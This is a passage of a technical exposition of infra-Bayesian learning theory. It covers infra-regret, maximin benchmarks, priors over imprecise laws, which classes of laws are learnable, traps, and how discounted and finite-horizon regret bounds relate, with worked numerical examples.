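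This example is easy because there are only two laws and they clearly disagree about the left lever. Kosoy warns in her thesis that regret bounds are often poor when every hypothesis is only an inequality on expected reward. She reports this as an obstacle from her early attempts and does not spell out the argument.

### Other things to compare the agent with

Suppose law 1 is true, and the left lever gives an average reward of 0.5 in every round. The right lever gives an average of 0.9 in the first 500 rounds and 0.2 in the last 500. An agent that always pulls left expects a total reward of 500 over the 1,000 rounds. Its regret depends on the benchmark.

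| Benchmark | Expected total | Shortfall of "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for this environment (right, then left) | 700 | 200 |
| Best single lever in hindsight (right) | 550 | 50 |
| Maximin value of law 1 | 500 | 0 |

The regret in ordinary bandit theory uses the benchmark of 700. We can split it into two parts:

700 − reward earned = (700 − 500) + (500 − reward earned)

The gap of 200 between the best total and the guaranteed total is the value lost by planning robustly. Even an agent that knows law 1 perfectly loses this value when it follows its safest plan. Infra-regret bounds limit only the loss from not knowing the law.

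The comparison with the best single lever comes from the theory of adversarial bandits, in which payouts may vary arbitrarily. The benchmark is what the agent would have earned by pulling that lever in every round, assuming that doing so would not have changed the later payouts.

For a fixed law, the best single lever in hindsight is a benchmark at least as high as the maximin value. The lever that attains the maximin value has an expected payout of at least v(M) in every round, so the best single lever does at least as well over the whole run. An algorithm with low regret in hindsight therefore also has low infra-regret. When there are few levers, ordinary adversarial bandit algorithms are enough.

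Kosoy accepts the weaker benchmark to handle problems where adversarial bandit algorithms fail. Her example is choosing the duration of every traffic signal in a city each day. There are infinitely many settings, a small change in one may cause a large change in traffic, and today's settings may alter drivers' habits next month. Adversarial bandit theory requires each day's reward to depend on the setting in some regular way, whereas Kosoy requires this only of the set of possible outcome distributions. Her algorithm aims only for the setting that works best under worst-case conditions, which she assumes is good enough.

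In problems with states, regret against the hindsight benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length for some set-valued decision processes, even with finitely many actions.

### Several true laws

The guaranteed value is a more demanding standard when an agent has many laws, because the agent has to match the highest value guaranteed by any true law. Add a third law to the example, under which the left lever pays at a rate between 0.4 and 0.7 and the right lever between 0.8 and 0.9. Its maximin value is 0.8. Suppose the real rates are always 0.5 for the left lever and 0.85 for the right. This environment is consistent with laws 1 and 3 but not law 2.

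If a policy's infra-regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 100 under each law, both true laws give a lower bound on its expected reward. Law 1 gives 500 − 100 = 400 and law 3 gives 800 − 100 = 700, so the policy's expected reward is at least 700. "Always pull left" has no infra-regret under law 1, but its expected reward here is only 500, so it cannot have low infra-regret under law 3.

Appel and Kosoy state the general result that an algorithm with low regret on every law in the class earns an average reward close to or above the highest maximin value among the true laws. The agent doesn't have to decide which true law is the right one, and no observation could refute any of them.

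The extreme case is a precise law, whose sets each contain a single distribution. For the law that gives the levers rates of exactly 0.5 and 0.85, the maximin value is the payout of the better lever, and infra-regret is ordinary regret. A class can mix precise and imprecise laws, so that the agent gets the classical guarantee when a precise law is true and a weaker one when only imprecise laws are. However, adding laws can raise the regret bound, because the agent has more to learn.

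### Negative shortfalls and empty laws

Infra-regret is a maximum over environments, but the agent may do better than the benchmark in a particular environment. If law 1 is true and the left lever always has an expected reward of 0.7 per round, "always left" has an expected total of 700 against a benchmark of 500, a shortfall of −200. In a stochastic bandit, the expected shortfall cannot be negative when the benchmark is the best arm. Because only totals count, a surplus in one stretch of rounds can also offset losses in another.

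Widening a law can reduce a policy's infra-regret without improving its behaviour. Suppose we change law 2 so that the right lever's rate may be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The maximin value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the infra-regret of "always left" falls from 500 to 0, although the policy earns no more than before.

In the extreme case, a law allows every payout rate for both levers. Its maximin value is 0, so every policy has an infra-regret of 0, including one that always picks the worse lever. A class that contains only this law is formally learnable even though there is nothing to learn. A regret bound should therefore be read alongside the maximin values of the laws it covers. Two algorithms can both have an infra-regret of at most 10 over 1,000 rounds while one guarantees a reward of 590 and the other guarantees nothing.

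### Whether the agent may toss a coin

The maximin value also depends on whether randomized choices count as actions. For example, suppose an agent wins 1 for naming the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, and somebody may refill the urn before every draw, with a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the only actions are "red" and "black", the maximin value is 0.4. A consistent environment may assign a different distribution to each action, so it can give red a probability of 0.4 when the agent says "red" and 0.6 when the agent says "black". Choosing by coin toss does not raise this value, because the distribution still depends on which action the coin selects.

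If the ball does not depend on how the coin lands, choosing by a fair coin flip raises the maximin value to 0.5, as with the bets on urn II. The policy "always say red" still has a worst case of 0.4 a round, but its infra-regret over 1,000 rounds rises from 0 to 100.

Both benchmarks are correct under different assumptions about the coin, and one formalism can express both assumptions. Kosoy treats randomized choice as a special case of deterministic choice by counting each mixture of actions as a single action. She models repeated zero-sum games this way. The opponent may know the probability of each of the agent's actions, but not the result of the random draw.

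For the urn, "toss a fair coin" becomes one action, and its outcome records both the coin and the ball. The law for this action can then state how far the agent trusts the coin:

- If the coin is exactly fair and independent of the ball, the value of the action is 0.5.
- If the coin is independent of the ball but its bias may be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the value is 0.49.
- If the ball's probability of red may depend on how the coin lands, while staying between 0.4 and 0.6, the value falls back to 0.4.

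The deterministic formalism is therefore more general than the randomized one, which assumes that the agent has a perfect source of private randomness.

### A prior over laws

Infra-regret concerns one law at a time. To sum up performance on a whole class, we can take the largest infra-regret over all its laws, or we can give each law a weight and average. The average is the infra-Bayes regret:

infra-Bayes regret of π = sum over laws M of (prior weight of M) × (infra-regret of π under M)

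With equal weights on laws 1 and 2 of the first example, "always left" has an infra-Bayes regret of 250 over 1,000 rounds. "Always right" has a regret of 300 under law 1 and 0 under law 2, so its infra-Bayes regret is the average, 150. An infra-Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest possible infra-Bayes regret and, as in the classical case, the highest average worst-case reward.

In an online discussion, a reader who had talked this definition over with Aram Ebtekar counted three levels of uncertainty in it: a probability mixture over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and ordinary probabilities within each distribution. The reader had no precise objection, but found it strange to treat the choice of law as random and then assume the worst about everything the law leaves open.

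Kosoy gave four replies. First, Bayesian regret and worst-case regret are both standard in classical theory, and the new versions are direct analogues. Second, the Bayesian version is optional, and her papers prove bounds that hold for every law in a class. Third, an agent can also have Knightian uncertainty about the weights themselves, by replacing the prior with a set of priors. Fourth, if an agent does have a prior over laws and judges policies by their average worst-case reward, infra-Bayes regret is exactly how far it falls short of an optimal policy that already knows the true law, so it is a natural measure of how well the agent learns which law holds.

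When regret is measured over a set of priors, the Bayesian and worst-case versions are the two extremes, with a single prior at one end and every prior at the other. With a single weight of 0.5 on law 2, the average regret is again 250 for "always left" and 150 for "always right". If the weight may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the largest average regrets are 375 and 225. If every weight is allowed, they are 500 and 300, which are the worst-case regrets.

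An agent with a prior over laws still evaluates each policy by a single credal set. For a given policy, choosing one distribution from each law's set and mixing them with the prior weights gives a new distribution over histories. All the distributions obtained this way form the credal set, and its worst-case expected reward is the prior-weighted average of the laws' worst-case expected rewards.

Pathak had expected credal sets to enter the definition elsewhere. He proposed keeping precise environments as hypotheses and ordinary regret as the measure, and using a credal set of distributions over those environments. The agent would minimize its average regret under the worst distribution in the set. This gives Bayesian regret if the set contains one distribution and worst-case regret if it contains all of them. Kosoy objected that the proposal does not address non-realizability, and Pathak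 agreed.

Suppose an agent guesses 1,000 bits, every other one of which is 0, and earns 1 for each correct guess. If its environments are all the sequences with this property, the true sequence is in the class, but the benchmark is an agent that knows every bit and scores 1,000. When the 500 unconstrained bits are fair coin tosses, any learner expects to get half of them wrong. Every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 250 on some sequence, and this loss of a quarter per round does not shrink with more rounds. If the agent instead has the single law "every other bit is 0" and a private coin, the benchmark is 750, the expected score it can guarantee by guessing 0 whenever a 0 is due and tossing the coin otherwise.

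A prior over laws still needs a justification, since a law is an incomplete description of the world. The same reader asked when an agent that cannot assign probabilities to outcomes could assign them to laws. Kosoy starts from a prior over complete descriptions of the world, which favours simple ones and is too large to compute with. For each description, the agent picks a manageable law that is true of it but leaves out detail. Each description's weight then goes to its law.

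She also offered a more practical reading, in which the weights don't represent beliefs and only set how much regret the agent tolerates under each law. Complex laws take longer to learn, so no bound can be the same for all laws unless their complexity is limited. A prior that gives complex laws small weights allows more regret under those laws. If the infra-Bayes regret is R, the infra-regret under a law with weight w is at most R/w. For example, if the infra-Bayes regret over 1,000 rounds is 5, the infra-regret is at most 10 under a law with weight 0.5 and at most 500 under a law with weight 0.01.

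## Which classes of laws can be learned

Whether any policy can make the infra-Bayes regret small depends on the class of laws, and some classes rule it out.

### Learnable classes and learnable priors

With discounting, a policy's worst-case reward under a law lies between 0 and 1, so its infra-regret does too. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose infra-regret tends to zero under every law in the class as γ approaches 1. A prior over laws is learnable if there is a family of policies whose infra-Bayes regret tends to zero.

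For precise laws, infra-regret is ordinary regret, so the definition of a learnable class is the classical one.

Infra-regret doesn't have to shrink at the same rate under all the laws. For example, a class could contain one law for every whole number n. Under law n, the left lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and the right lever pays nothing the first n times the agent pulls it and 1 every time after that. The agent can pull the right lever up to N times, where N is the square root of the effective horizon, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to the left lever for good.

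With an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds, N is 100, and this policy is optimal under law 50. Under law 1,000 the maximin value is about 0.90, but the agent gives up too early and is guaranteed only 0.495, so its infra-regret is about 0.41. With an effective horizon of four million rounds, N is 2,000, and the infra-regret under law 1,000 is zero. Under every law, the infra-regret reaches zero once the horizon is long enough, so the class is learnable.

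At any given γ, however, no choice of N makes the infra-regret small under all the laws at once. Let x be the share of the total discounted weight that the N test rounds carry. If the right lever needs too many pulls to be worth testing, the agent loses 0.5x by testing it. If the lever needs exactly N pulls, the agent quits just before it starts to give reward and loses at least 0.5(1 − x). The larger of these two losses is always at least 0.25.

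### Why an optimal policy exists

It isn't obvious that some policy achieves the highest average worst-case reward under a prior, because a set of values can have an upper limit that none of them reaches. For example, if action n gives reward 1 − 1/n for every positive whole number n, no action is best.

With finitely many actions and observations, an optimal deterministic policy always exists. The proof has two parts.

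The first part is continuity. If two policies respond identically to every history for the first T rounds, they produce the same probabilities for those rounds in any environment. Only later rewards can differ, and these carry γ^T of the total weight, so the policies' expected rewards differ by at most γ^T in every environment. The same bound holds for their worst-case rewards under any law, and for the averages of those worst-case rewards over a prior. At γ = 0.99, if two policies agree for the first 500 rounds, all three differences are below 0.007.

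The second part is compactness, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* establishes for the set of deterministic policies. Some sequence of policies has average worst-case rewards that approach the upper limit. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies start with the same action. Among those, infinitely many respond in the same way to every first observation, because there are only finitely many ways to respond. Repeating this for each round defines a single policy. For every T, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree with it for the first T rounds, so its value is within γ^T of the upper limit. Its value therefore equals the upper limit.

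Continuity can fail if outcomes depend on what the agent would do in the distant future. Suppose a perfect predictor reads the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 in every round if the agent will ever press a certain button, and 0 otherwise. The agent loses one round's reward when it presses the button. Pressing it later is always better, because the lost reward is discounted more, but never pressing it earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. In a law made up of environments, the next observation depends only on the history so far, so this case cannot arise. The 2020 theory allows predictors of the agent's policy, but very late changes to the policy must have little effect on the present.

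The proof doesn't show how to find the optimal policy. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, finding it is usually computationally intractable, so a theorem about every policy with low regret is more useful than one about the optimal policy alone.

### Optimal policies learn whatever can be learned

If a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law positive weight, then the infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Kosoy and Appel proved this in 2020 for hypotheses more general than credal sets. To prove it for credal sets, let the laws be M₁, M₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, and let π_γ be a family of policies that learns them.

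1. *The infra-Bayes regret of π_γ tends to zero.* Choose any small number ε. The weights add up to 1, so all but finitely many of the laws together have a weight below ε/2. Infra-regret is at most 1, so these laws add less than ε/2 to the average. Under each of the finitely many other laws, the infra-regret of π_γ falls below ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1, so together they also add less than ε/2. The infra-Bayes regret is then below ε.
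2. *The infra-Bayes regret of the optimal policies tends to zero.* For each γ, the optimal policy has the lowest infra-Bayes regret of all policies, so its regret is at most that of π_γ.
3. *The infra-regret of the optimal policies tends to zero under each law.* Infra-regret is never negative, so the terms of the average can't cancel. The infra-regret under Mᵢ is at most the infra-Bayes regret divided by wᵢ, and wᵢ doesn't change as γ approaches 1.

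For example, if the infra-Bayes regret is 0.001, the infra-regret under a law with weight 0.01 is at most 0.1.

The prior's weights affect how quickly the agent learns each law but not whether the class is learnable. If the infra-Bayes regret of some policies tends to zero under one prior with positive weights, then those policies learn every law in the class (step 3), so their infra-Bayes regret also tends to zero under every other prior on the class (step 1).

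None of these steps depends on how many distributions a law contains, so the theorem for precise environments has the same proof. But the restriction to countable classes is less severe for laws. Consider a bandit whose levers pay at rates of 1/√2 (about 0.7071) and 0.5. If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are all the bandits with rational payout rates, none of them is true. The class of all laws that give each lever a range with rational endpoints is also countable, and it includes the law with ranges 0.70 to 0.71 and 0.49 to 0.51, which is true of the bandit and has a maximin value of 0.70. Narrower laws in the class guarantee 0.707, 0.7071 and so on, so an agent that learns the class earns, in the limit, as much per round as the better lever pays. It may need a very long horizon to benefit from the narrow laws, because the prior has to spread its weight over infinitely many of them.

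### Deterministic and stochastic policies

The theorem also holds for stochastic policies if the maximin value is defined as the best that any stochastic policy can guarantee. Infra-regret then still lies between 0 and 1, and the proof otherwise only requires that an optimal policy exists. One exists when there are finitely many actions, because the set of stochastic policies is then compact and a slight change in the action probabilities of the early rounds changes the expected reward only slightly in all environments.

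With precise environments, deterministic policies can learn any countable class that stochastic policies can, so it makes no difference which kind the definition of learnability allows. The proof in *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses the fact that any stochastic policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. The stochastic policy's Bayesian regret is therefore an average of theirs, and at least one of them has no higher regret.

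This argument fails for laws because the worst case of a mixture can be better than the worst case of every policy in it. When the agent names the colour of a ball drawn from a refilled urn, a private fair coin raises its maximin value from 0.4 to 0.5 a round. Every deterministic policy has an infra-regret of at least 0.1 a round against the 0.5 benchmark, however patient the agent is, although deterministic policies can learn the law when the benchmark is 0.4. A claim that a class of laws is learnable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policies the agent and the benchmark may use.

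### From finite classes to countable ones

A countable class of laws is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves this for environments and notes that the same proof works for laws.

We number the laws. For each n, some family of policies learns the first n laws. Since there are only finitely many of these laws, the family's infra-regret is at most 1/n under all of them once the discount factor γ exceeds some threshold γₙ. We can raise the thresholds where necessary so that they increase towards 1. An agent whose discount factor lies between γₙ and γₙ₊₁ then uses the policy from the nth family. For any n ≥ i, the agent's infra-regret under law i is at most 1/n once γ exceeds γₙ, so it tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

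A more patient agent prepares for more laws. For example, the agent described earlier tests the right lever for longer as its horizon grows. The theorem gives no learning rate, because the thresholds can approach 1 as quickly as the class requires.

It follows that a countable class that is not learnable has a finite subset that is not learnable. An uncountable class may have no such subset. For example, let each infinite sequence of bits be an environment in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. With finitely many sequences, the agent soon finds out which one it faces. But if fair coin tosses determine the sequence, every policy gets half of the guesses wrong on average at every γ, while an agent that knew the sequence would get them all right. So for any family of policies, there are sequences on which its regret does not tend to zero.

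### Bandits and processes with hidden states

All classes of bandits with credal outcomes are learnable, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also shows. These bandits have finitely many actions and observations, the reward is a known function of the action and the observation, and each law's credal sets are the same in every round. The agent can use the same policy as for ordinary bandits, usually taking the action with the highest average reward so far and exploring the others less and less often.

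Suppose that law M is true and that action a has the highest worst-case reward, v(M). Each time the agent takes a, its expected reward is at least v(M), whatever has happened before. After many tries, the average for a is therefore very unlikely to be much below v(M). The agent's preferred action at any moment has an average at least as high as that of a. Each action had therefore averaged about v(M) or more per try up to the last time the agent preferred it. Summed over all actions, the total reward is at least about v(M) per round, minus the reward lost to exploration, which becomes negligible for a patient agent.

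This works even if the environment misleads the agent. Suppose the law allows the left lever to pay at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 and the right lever at 0.2 to 0.9, so the maximin value is 0.5. In fact, the left lever always pays at 0.5, while the right one pays at 0.9 for its first 500 pulls and at 0.2 from then on. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that has settled on the right lever keeps pulling it for about 667 rounds after the drop, until the lever's average payoff falls to 0.5. Switching immediately would have earned about 200 more. But the agent has still earned an average of 0.5 a round over the whole stretch, and the law guarantees no more than that, so its infra-regret is about zero.

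The policy does not use the list of laws, so it learns all such bandits together, even when the class is uncountable. Kosoy's thesis gives rates in place of this limit result.

A wider class covers processes in which actions have lasting effects and the agent can't see the state. Such a law, a crisp infra-POMDP (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process), has:

- a set of states and a starting state
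- a rule that determines the agent's observation from the current state
- a credal set of distributions over the next state for each state and action

The environment may pick any distribution in the relevant set in each round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* credits Kosoy with the theorem that any class of these laws is learnable if each law has finitely many states and is communicating. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever the environment does within the law. The post states the theorem without proof, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the bandit result.

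The condition has to hold in the worst case. Suppose two rooms are connected by a door that opens with a probability between 0.1 and 1 at each attempt. After 44 attempts, the chance that the door is still closed is below 1%, and an agent that keeps trying gets through with probability 1. If the range starts at 0, the door may stay shut forever, so the law is not communicating, even though a door with any fixed positive probability would open eventually.

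Some laws that are not communicating can also be learned. For processes whose state the agent can work out from the history, Kosoy says it is enough that the agent can always force a return to the starting state. This rules out dead ends that the agent can never leave, but allows those it can escape.

Learnability also depends on how the agent values a credal set. Kosoy has considered rules other than the worst case, such as giving weight t to the best expected reward in the set and 1 − t to the worst. With t = 0.3, a set with expected rewards from 0.2 to 0.9 is worth 0.41. Finite communicating classes are learnable under this rule too. They are not always learnable if the agent adds up two separate worst cases, such as the amounts of food and warmth it can be sure of. Rules that never value a larger set less than a smaller one also seem to allow learning, but they amount to assuming that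 the environment cooperates. Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rules allow it. If none do, learnability would be an argument for worst-case reasoning that doesn't rely on axioms about preferences.

### Putting a trap inside one law

Traps can make a class of laws unlearnable, as they can a class of environments. Each of the two heaven-and-hell environments is also a law containing only that environment, so no class that includes both laws is learnable.

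We can instead put both environments into a single law, so that the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. The class containing only this law is learnable, as is any class with one member, because the agent can follow the best policy for that law from the start.

| Class | Policies allowed | Maximin value | Infra-regret of "go left" | Infra-regret of a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
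| Two laws, one environment each | Deterministic or stochastic | 1 under each | 0 under one, 1 under the other | 0.5 under each |
| One law with both environments | Deterministic | 0 | 0 | Not allowed |
| One law with both environments | Stochastic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With deterministic policies, either direction may lead to hell, so the law guarantees only 0 and every policy has zero infra-regret. The regret is zero because the benchmark fell from 1 to 0, and the agent is no safer than before. If the agent can toss a private coin, the law guarantees 0.5. The agent achieves this by using the coin to choose a direction, but it still goes to hell half the time.

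Merging the environments is more useful if the agent has a safe option. If a third option in the first round leads to a reward of 0.6 in every round in both environments, the merged law has a maximin value of 0.6, whether or not the agent can flip a coin, and only the safe option guarantees it. If the environments are separate laws, the safe option has an infra-regret of 0.4 under each. No policy does better under both, so the class is still not learnable. A Bayesian agent that gives the environments weights of 0.7 and 0.3 expects a reward of 0.7 from the option more likely to lead to heaven, so it takes that option despite the 30% chance of hell.

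Several laws can be merged into one law under which any of them may hold from the start. If the class is finite and learnable, the merged law's maximin value approaches the lowest of the separate values as γ approaches 1. For example, two of the earlier laws for a pair of levers have maximin values of 0.5 and 0.6. A policy that learns both guarantees nearly 0.5 under the first and nearly 0.6 under the second, so the merged law's maximin value approaches 0.5. In the trap, both environments have a maximin value of 1, but the merged law's value is at most 0.5. If such a gap persists as γ approaches 1, the class is not learnable.

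## Discounting, horizons and finite-time guarantees

The definition of a learnable class requires infra-regret to vanish as the discount factor γ approaches 1, but it doesn't limit how close γ must be to 1 before the regret is small. The later papers by Kosoy, Appel and Pathak instead bound the regret over a fixed number of rounds T.

### Why the early theory takes a limit

The early theory concerns an agent in an open world with no last round. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* compares this agent to a bird that doesn't know when it will die and so values seeds now more than seeds later. For such an agent, more time to learn means a higher γ. The early work also focused mainly on which classes an agent can learn at all, and many of the broad classes it considers have no common learning rate.

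The limit γ → 1 only makes sense if the laws don't depend on γ. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a stove that burns the agent a certain number of times and turns things to gold after that. If the number is 1,000, a patient enough agent can test the stove with negligible loss. But if the law sets the number at half the effective horizon, which is 50 touches at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.9999, the test always uses up about 39% of the total discounted weight.

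With a fixed horizon T, researchers can compare their results directly with the √T rates of ordinary bandit theory and ask how much computing time a learner needs. But the agent has to know T in advance, and the bound doesn't cover any round after T. A policy designed for 1,000 rounds could choose the worst action from round 1,001 onwards without violating its bound.

### Four separate distinctions

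Guarantees differ in four ways, and the choice between γ and T settles only the last of them:

- A limit result shows only that the average loss tends to zero. A rate also bounds the loss at finite times.
- Some policies depend on γ or T. An anytime policy satisfies its bound at every horizon without knowing the horizon.
- A uniform bound is the same for every hypothesis in the class. A hypothesis-dependent bound may be small for one hypothesis and enormous for another.
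- A discounted sum gives early rounds more weight, while a plain sum counts T rounds equally.

The results described so far combine these properties in different ways.

| Result | Limit or rate | Policy | Bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies learn any learnable countable class | Limit | One for each γ | Hypothesis-dependent | Discounted |
| Thompson sampling in recoverable environments | Limit | Anytime | Hypothesis-dependent | Plain |
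| Learning about traps from an advisor | Rate | One for each γ | Uniform over a finite class | Discounted |
| Appel and Kosoy's bounds for laws | Rate | One for each T | Uniform | Plain |

### From a plain sum to a discounted one

In a bandit, a bound on the plain sum implies one on the discounted sum. Take a law with maximin value v whose credal sets are the same in every round, and any environment consistent with it. Let d₁, d₂, … be the expected shortfalls from v in each round, and let Rₜ be the sum of the first t of them. The normalized discounted regret in this environment is

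(1 − γ) × (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

Each dₜ equals Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁, with R₀ = 0. After this substitution, Rₜ appears twice, once multiplied by γ^(t−1) and once by −γ^t. The difference is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), so the regret equals

(1 − γ)² × (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Summation by parts turns the discounted regret into 1 − γ times a weighted average of the plain regret over the first t rounds. The weight for each t is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), which is the probability that an agent lives for exactly t rounds if it has a 1 − γ chance of dying after each round. The discounted regret is therefore 1 − γ times the expected plain regret of an agent whose lifespan is random and averages 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

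Now suppose that Rₜ is at most C√t for every t. For γ close to 1, the sum √1 + γ√2 + γ²√3 + … is about 0.89 × (1 − γ)^(−3/2), where 0.89 stands for half the square root of π. This gives

normalized discounted regret ≤ about 0.89 × C × √(1 − γ)

With C = 1, the bound is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.009 at γ = 0.9999. More generally, if Rₜ is at most C × t^p with p between 0 and 1, the discounted regret is at most C × (1 − γ)^(1−p). The same bound applies to the infra-regret, since the argument holds in every consistent environment.

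The argument requires the benchmark to be the same in every round. In a bandit it is, because repeating the best action guarantees v each time, whatever γ is. When actions have lasting effects, the best policy can depend on γ. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 a round where it is, or spend one round earning nothing to reach a place where it earns 0.6 a round. Moving is better only if 0.6γ > 0.5, or γ above about 0.83. An agent with γ = 0.8 maximizes its discounted reward by staying, so it has no discounted regret, but its plain regret keeps growing by 0.1 a round.

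Leike and colleagues give an example of the opposite disagreement. Suppose an agent pulls a lever that pays 0.5 on average in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lever that pays 0.7 on average in all other rounds. Its plain regret after a million rounds is only 4. But if γ = 0.9, then at the start of every round in which it pulls the worse lever, its expected discounted reward from then on is at least 0.02 below the best possible, so the gap does not approach zero.

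The argument also requires an anytime bound, because it uses Rₜ for every t. A policy designed for T = 100 has no guarantee after round 100, and at γ = 0.99 those later rounds carry about 37% of the weight. The agent could choose a larger T to suit its γ and accept that it may lose everything after round T. Its discounted regret is then at most (1 − γ)C√T + γ^T. This uses the fact that regret at any round before T is also at most C√T, since the environment could give the worst allowed outcomes from that round on and keep the regret from falling. For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the best T is around 350, which gives a bound of about 0.22, more than twice the anytime bound.

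### The doubling trick

The doubling trick turns a policy that needs to know T into an anytime policy. The agent runs the policy for 1 round, then restarts it for 2 rounds, then for 4, and so on, each time telling it the length of the new phase and discarding everything it has learned. If a phase of m rounds costs at most C√m, the total cost is at most

C × (1 + √2 + √4 + √8 + …)

where the last phase is no longer than T. This is a geometric series, and its sum is at most 3.41 × C√T. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculated that the best growth factor is about 2.62 instead of 2, but this only reduces the constant to 3.33. If the phases all have the same length, the regret is typically proportional to T, because the agent keeps paying for the same lessons.

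Besson and Kaufmann studied the doubling trick for ordinary bandits. It also works for laws whose credal sets stay the same, because each phase's bound holds whatever happened before that phase. Appel and Kosoy rely on this. Their algorithm uses the horizon T to simplify the analysis, and they note that the doubling trick or more refined methods would make it anytime.

With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the doubled policy has a discounted regret of at most about 0.30, compared with 0.22 for a policy designed for that γ. However, the same doubled policy has a regret bound for every γ, and this bound is lower than the designed policy's once the effective horizon exceeds a few hundred thousand rounds.

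The doubling trick increases regret by a larger factor for policies with logarithmic regret. If a policy loses c × ln m in a phase of m rounds, it loses about 132c over twenty doubling phases, which cover about a million rounds. A policy that knew the horizon would lose about 14c. Besson and Kaufmann prove that phases growing by a constant factor always raise a regret of order ln T to order (ln T)². Restarting at rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on keeps the regret logarithmic, but such schedules only come close to preserving √T bounds. For ordinary bandits, some anytime algorithms achieve the optimal √(KT) rate without the trick.

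### Bounds for a whole class and bounds for one hypothesis

The same algorithm can have both a uniform and a hypothesis-dependent bound. Kosoy describes the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms it has tried less often. With K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, UCB's regret satisfies both of these bounds:

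- 8√(KT ln T) + 3K on every bandit
- 16K ln T / g + 3K on a bandit whose best arm is better than the next best by g

For a two-armed bandit with g = 0.4, the uniform bound is about 3,400 at T = 10,000 and 42,000 at T = 1,000,000, while the bound that depends on g rises only from about 740 to 1,100. However, the second bound grows without limit as g shrinks, so it gives no common bound for all bandits.

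Under Appel and Kosoy's uniform definition, a class is power-law learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on T, has regret of order T^p or less on the worst law in the class, for some p below 1. This is stricter than requiring the average regret to vanish. Regret of T/ln T, for example, has a vanishing average but grows faster than T^p for every p below 1.

| Regret over T rounds | Power law with p < 1? | Average loss at T = 1,000,000 | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
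|---|---|---|---|
| √T | Yes | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T^0.9 | Yes | 0.25 | 10²⁰ |
| T/ln T | No | 0.07 | About 10⁴³ |

A power law close to T is not much use either, and for realistic horizons T^0.9 is worse than T/ln T.

Kosoy and Pathak have another reason to insist on a power law. They want learners that run in polynomial time, and if sublinear regret were enough, a learner that needs exponential time could qualify by delaying its computations. Suppose a learner needs 2^m steps to learn from m rounds of data, after which its average loss is 1/√m. If it uses only about log₂ t rounds of data by round t, it needs about t steps. Its average loss still tends to zero, but it is about 0.22 after a million rounds.

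The doubling trick preserves the exponent of any regret bound of order T^a with 0 < a < 1, so a power-law learnable class of bandits has a single anytime policy whose regret bound has the same exponent. By the conversion above, this policy's discounted regret tends to zero, so the class is learnable in the limit.

Bounded regret on each law does not imply a useful regret bound over the whole class. Suppose there are infinitely many levers, and under law n lever n always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. An agent that tries the levers in order until one gives a reward has total regret at most n − 1 under law n, however long it runs. But for any policy and any horizon T, if we choose the rewarding lever uniformly at random from the first N, the agent finds it within T rounds with probability at most T/N. As N grows, the expected regret approaches T, so the worst-case regret over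 the class is T, the same as for an agent that never learns.

Two actions are enough to cause the same problem. Suppose a box has two buttons and opens when the agent enters the right code, which can be any length. It then gives a reward of 1 in every round. There are about a million codes of 20 presses, so if the right one is chosen at random, an agent has at most about a 0.1% chance of entering it within 1,000 rounds.

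### What the prior weight does

It makes sense to try the levers in order of prior weight, heaviest first. At most 1/w laws can have a weight of w or more, so the agent loses less than 1/w rounds under a law with weight w. Under a simplicity prior, a law with a 20-bit description might have a weight of about one in a million, which gives a bound of about a million rounds. The bound must depend on the law, since the weights of infinitely many laws can't all stay above a fixed positive number. A different order would reduce the loss under some laws and increase it under others.

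At any finite horizon, bounds derived from infra-Bayes regret are informative for only a limited number of laws. If the infra-Bayes regret over T rounds is R, the regret bound for a law with prior weight w is R/w, which improves on the trivial bound T only if w > R/T. Because the weights sum to at most 1, fewer than T/R laws can meet this condition. With R = √T and T = 10,000, the bound is informative for fewer than 100 laws, however many the class contains. If R/T tends to zero, the bound eventually becomes informative for every law with positive weight, but the time this takes depends on the weight. The theorem that infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class therefore gives no rate.

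For a finite class of N laws with equal weights, the same step gives a uniform bound that is a factor of N larger. Kosoy obtains the uniform bound for agents with an advisor this way.

A small weight often does much less harm, because one observation can be evidence about many laws at once. For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy's bound on the agent's prediction error contains the logarithm of the number of laws, because each law starts with the same weight. With unequal weights, the corresponding term for a law of weight w is ln(1/w), which is about 14 for a weight of one in a million. This term limits prediction error, but regret also depends on how much reward the agent loses while collecting the observations.

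Some countable classes have uniform regret bounds. For example, √T regret is possible across all two-lever bandits with rational payout rates. The difficulty arises with a simplicity prior over all computable laws, because that class includes the code boxes.

### One life without resets

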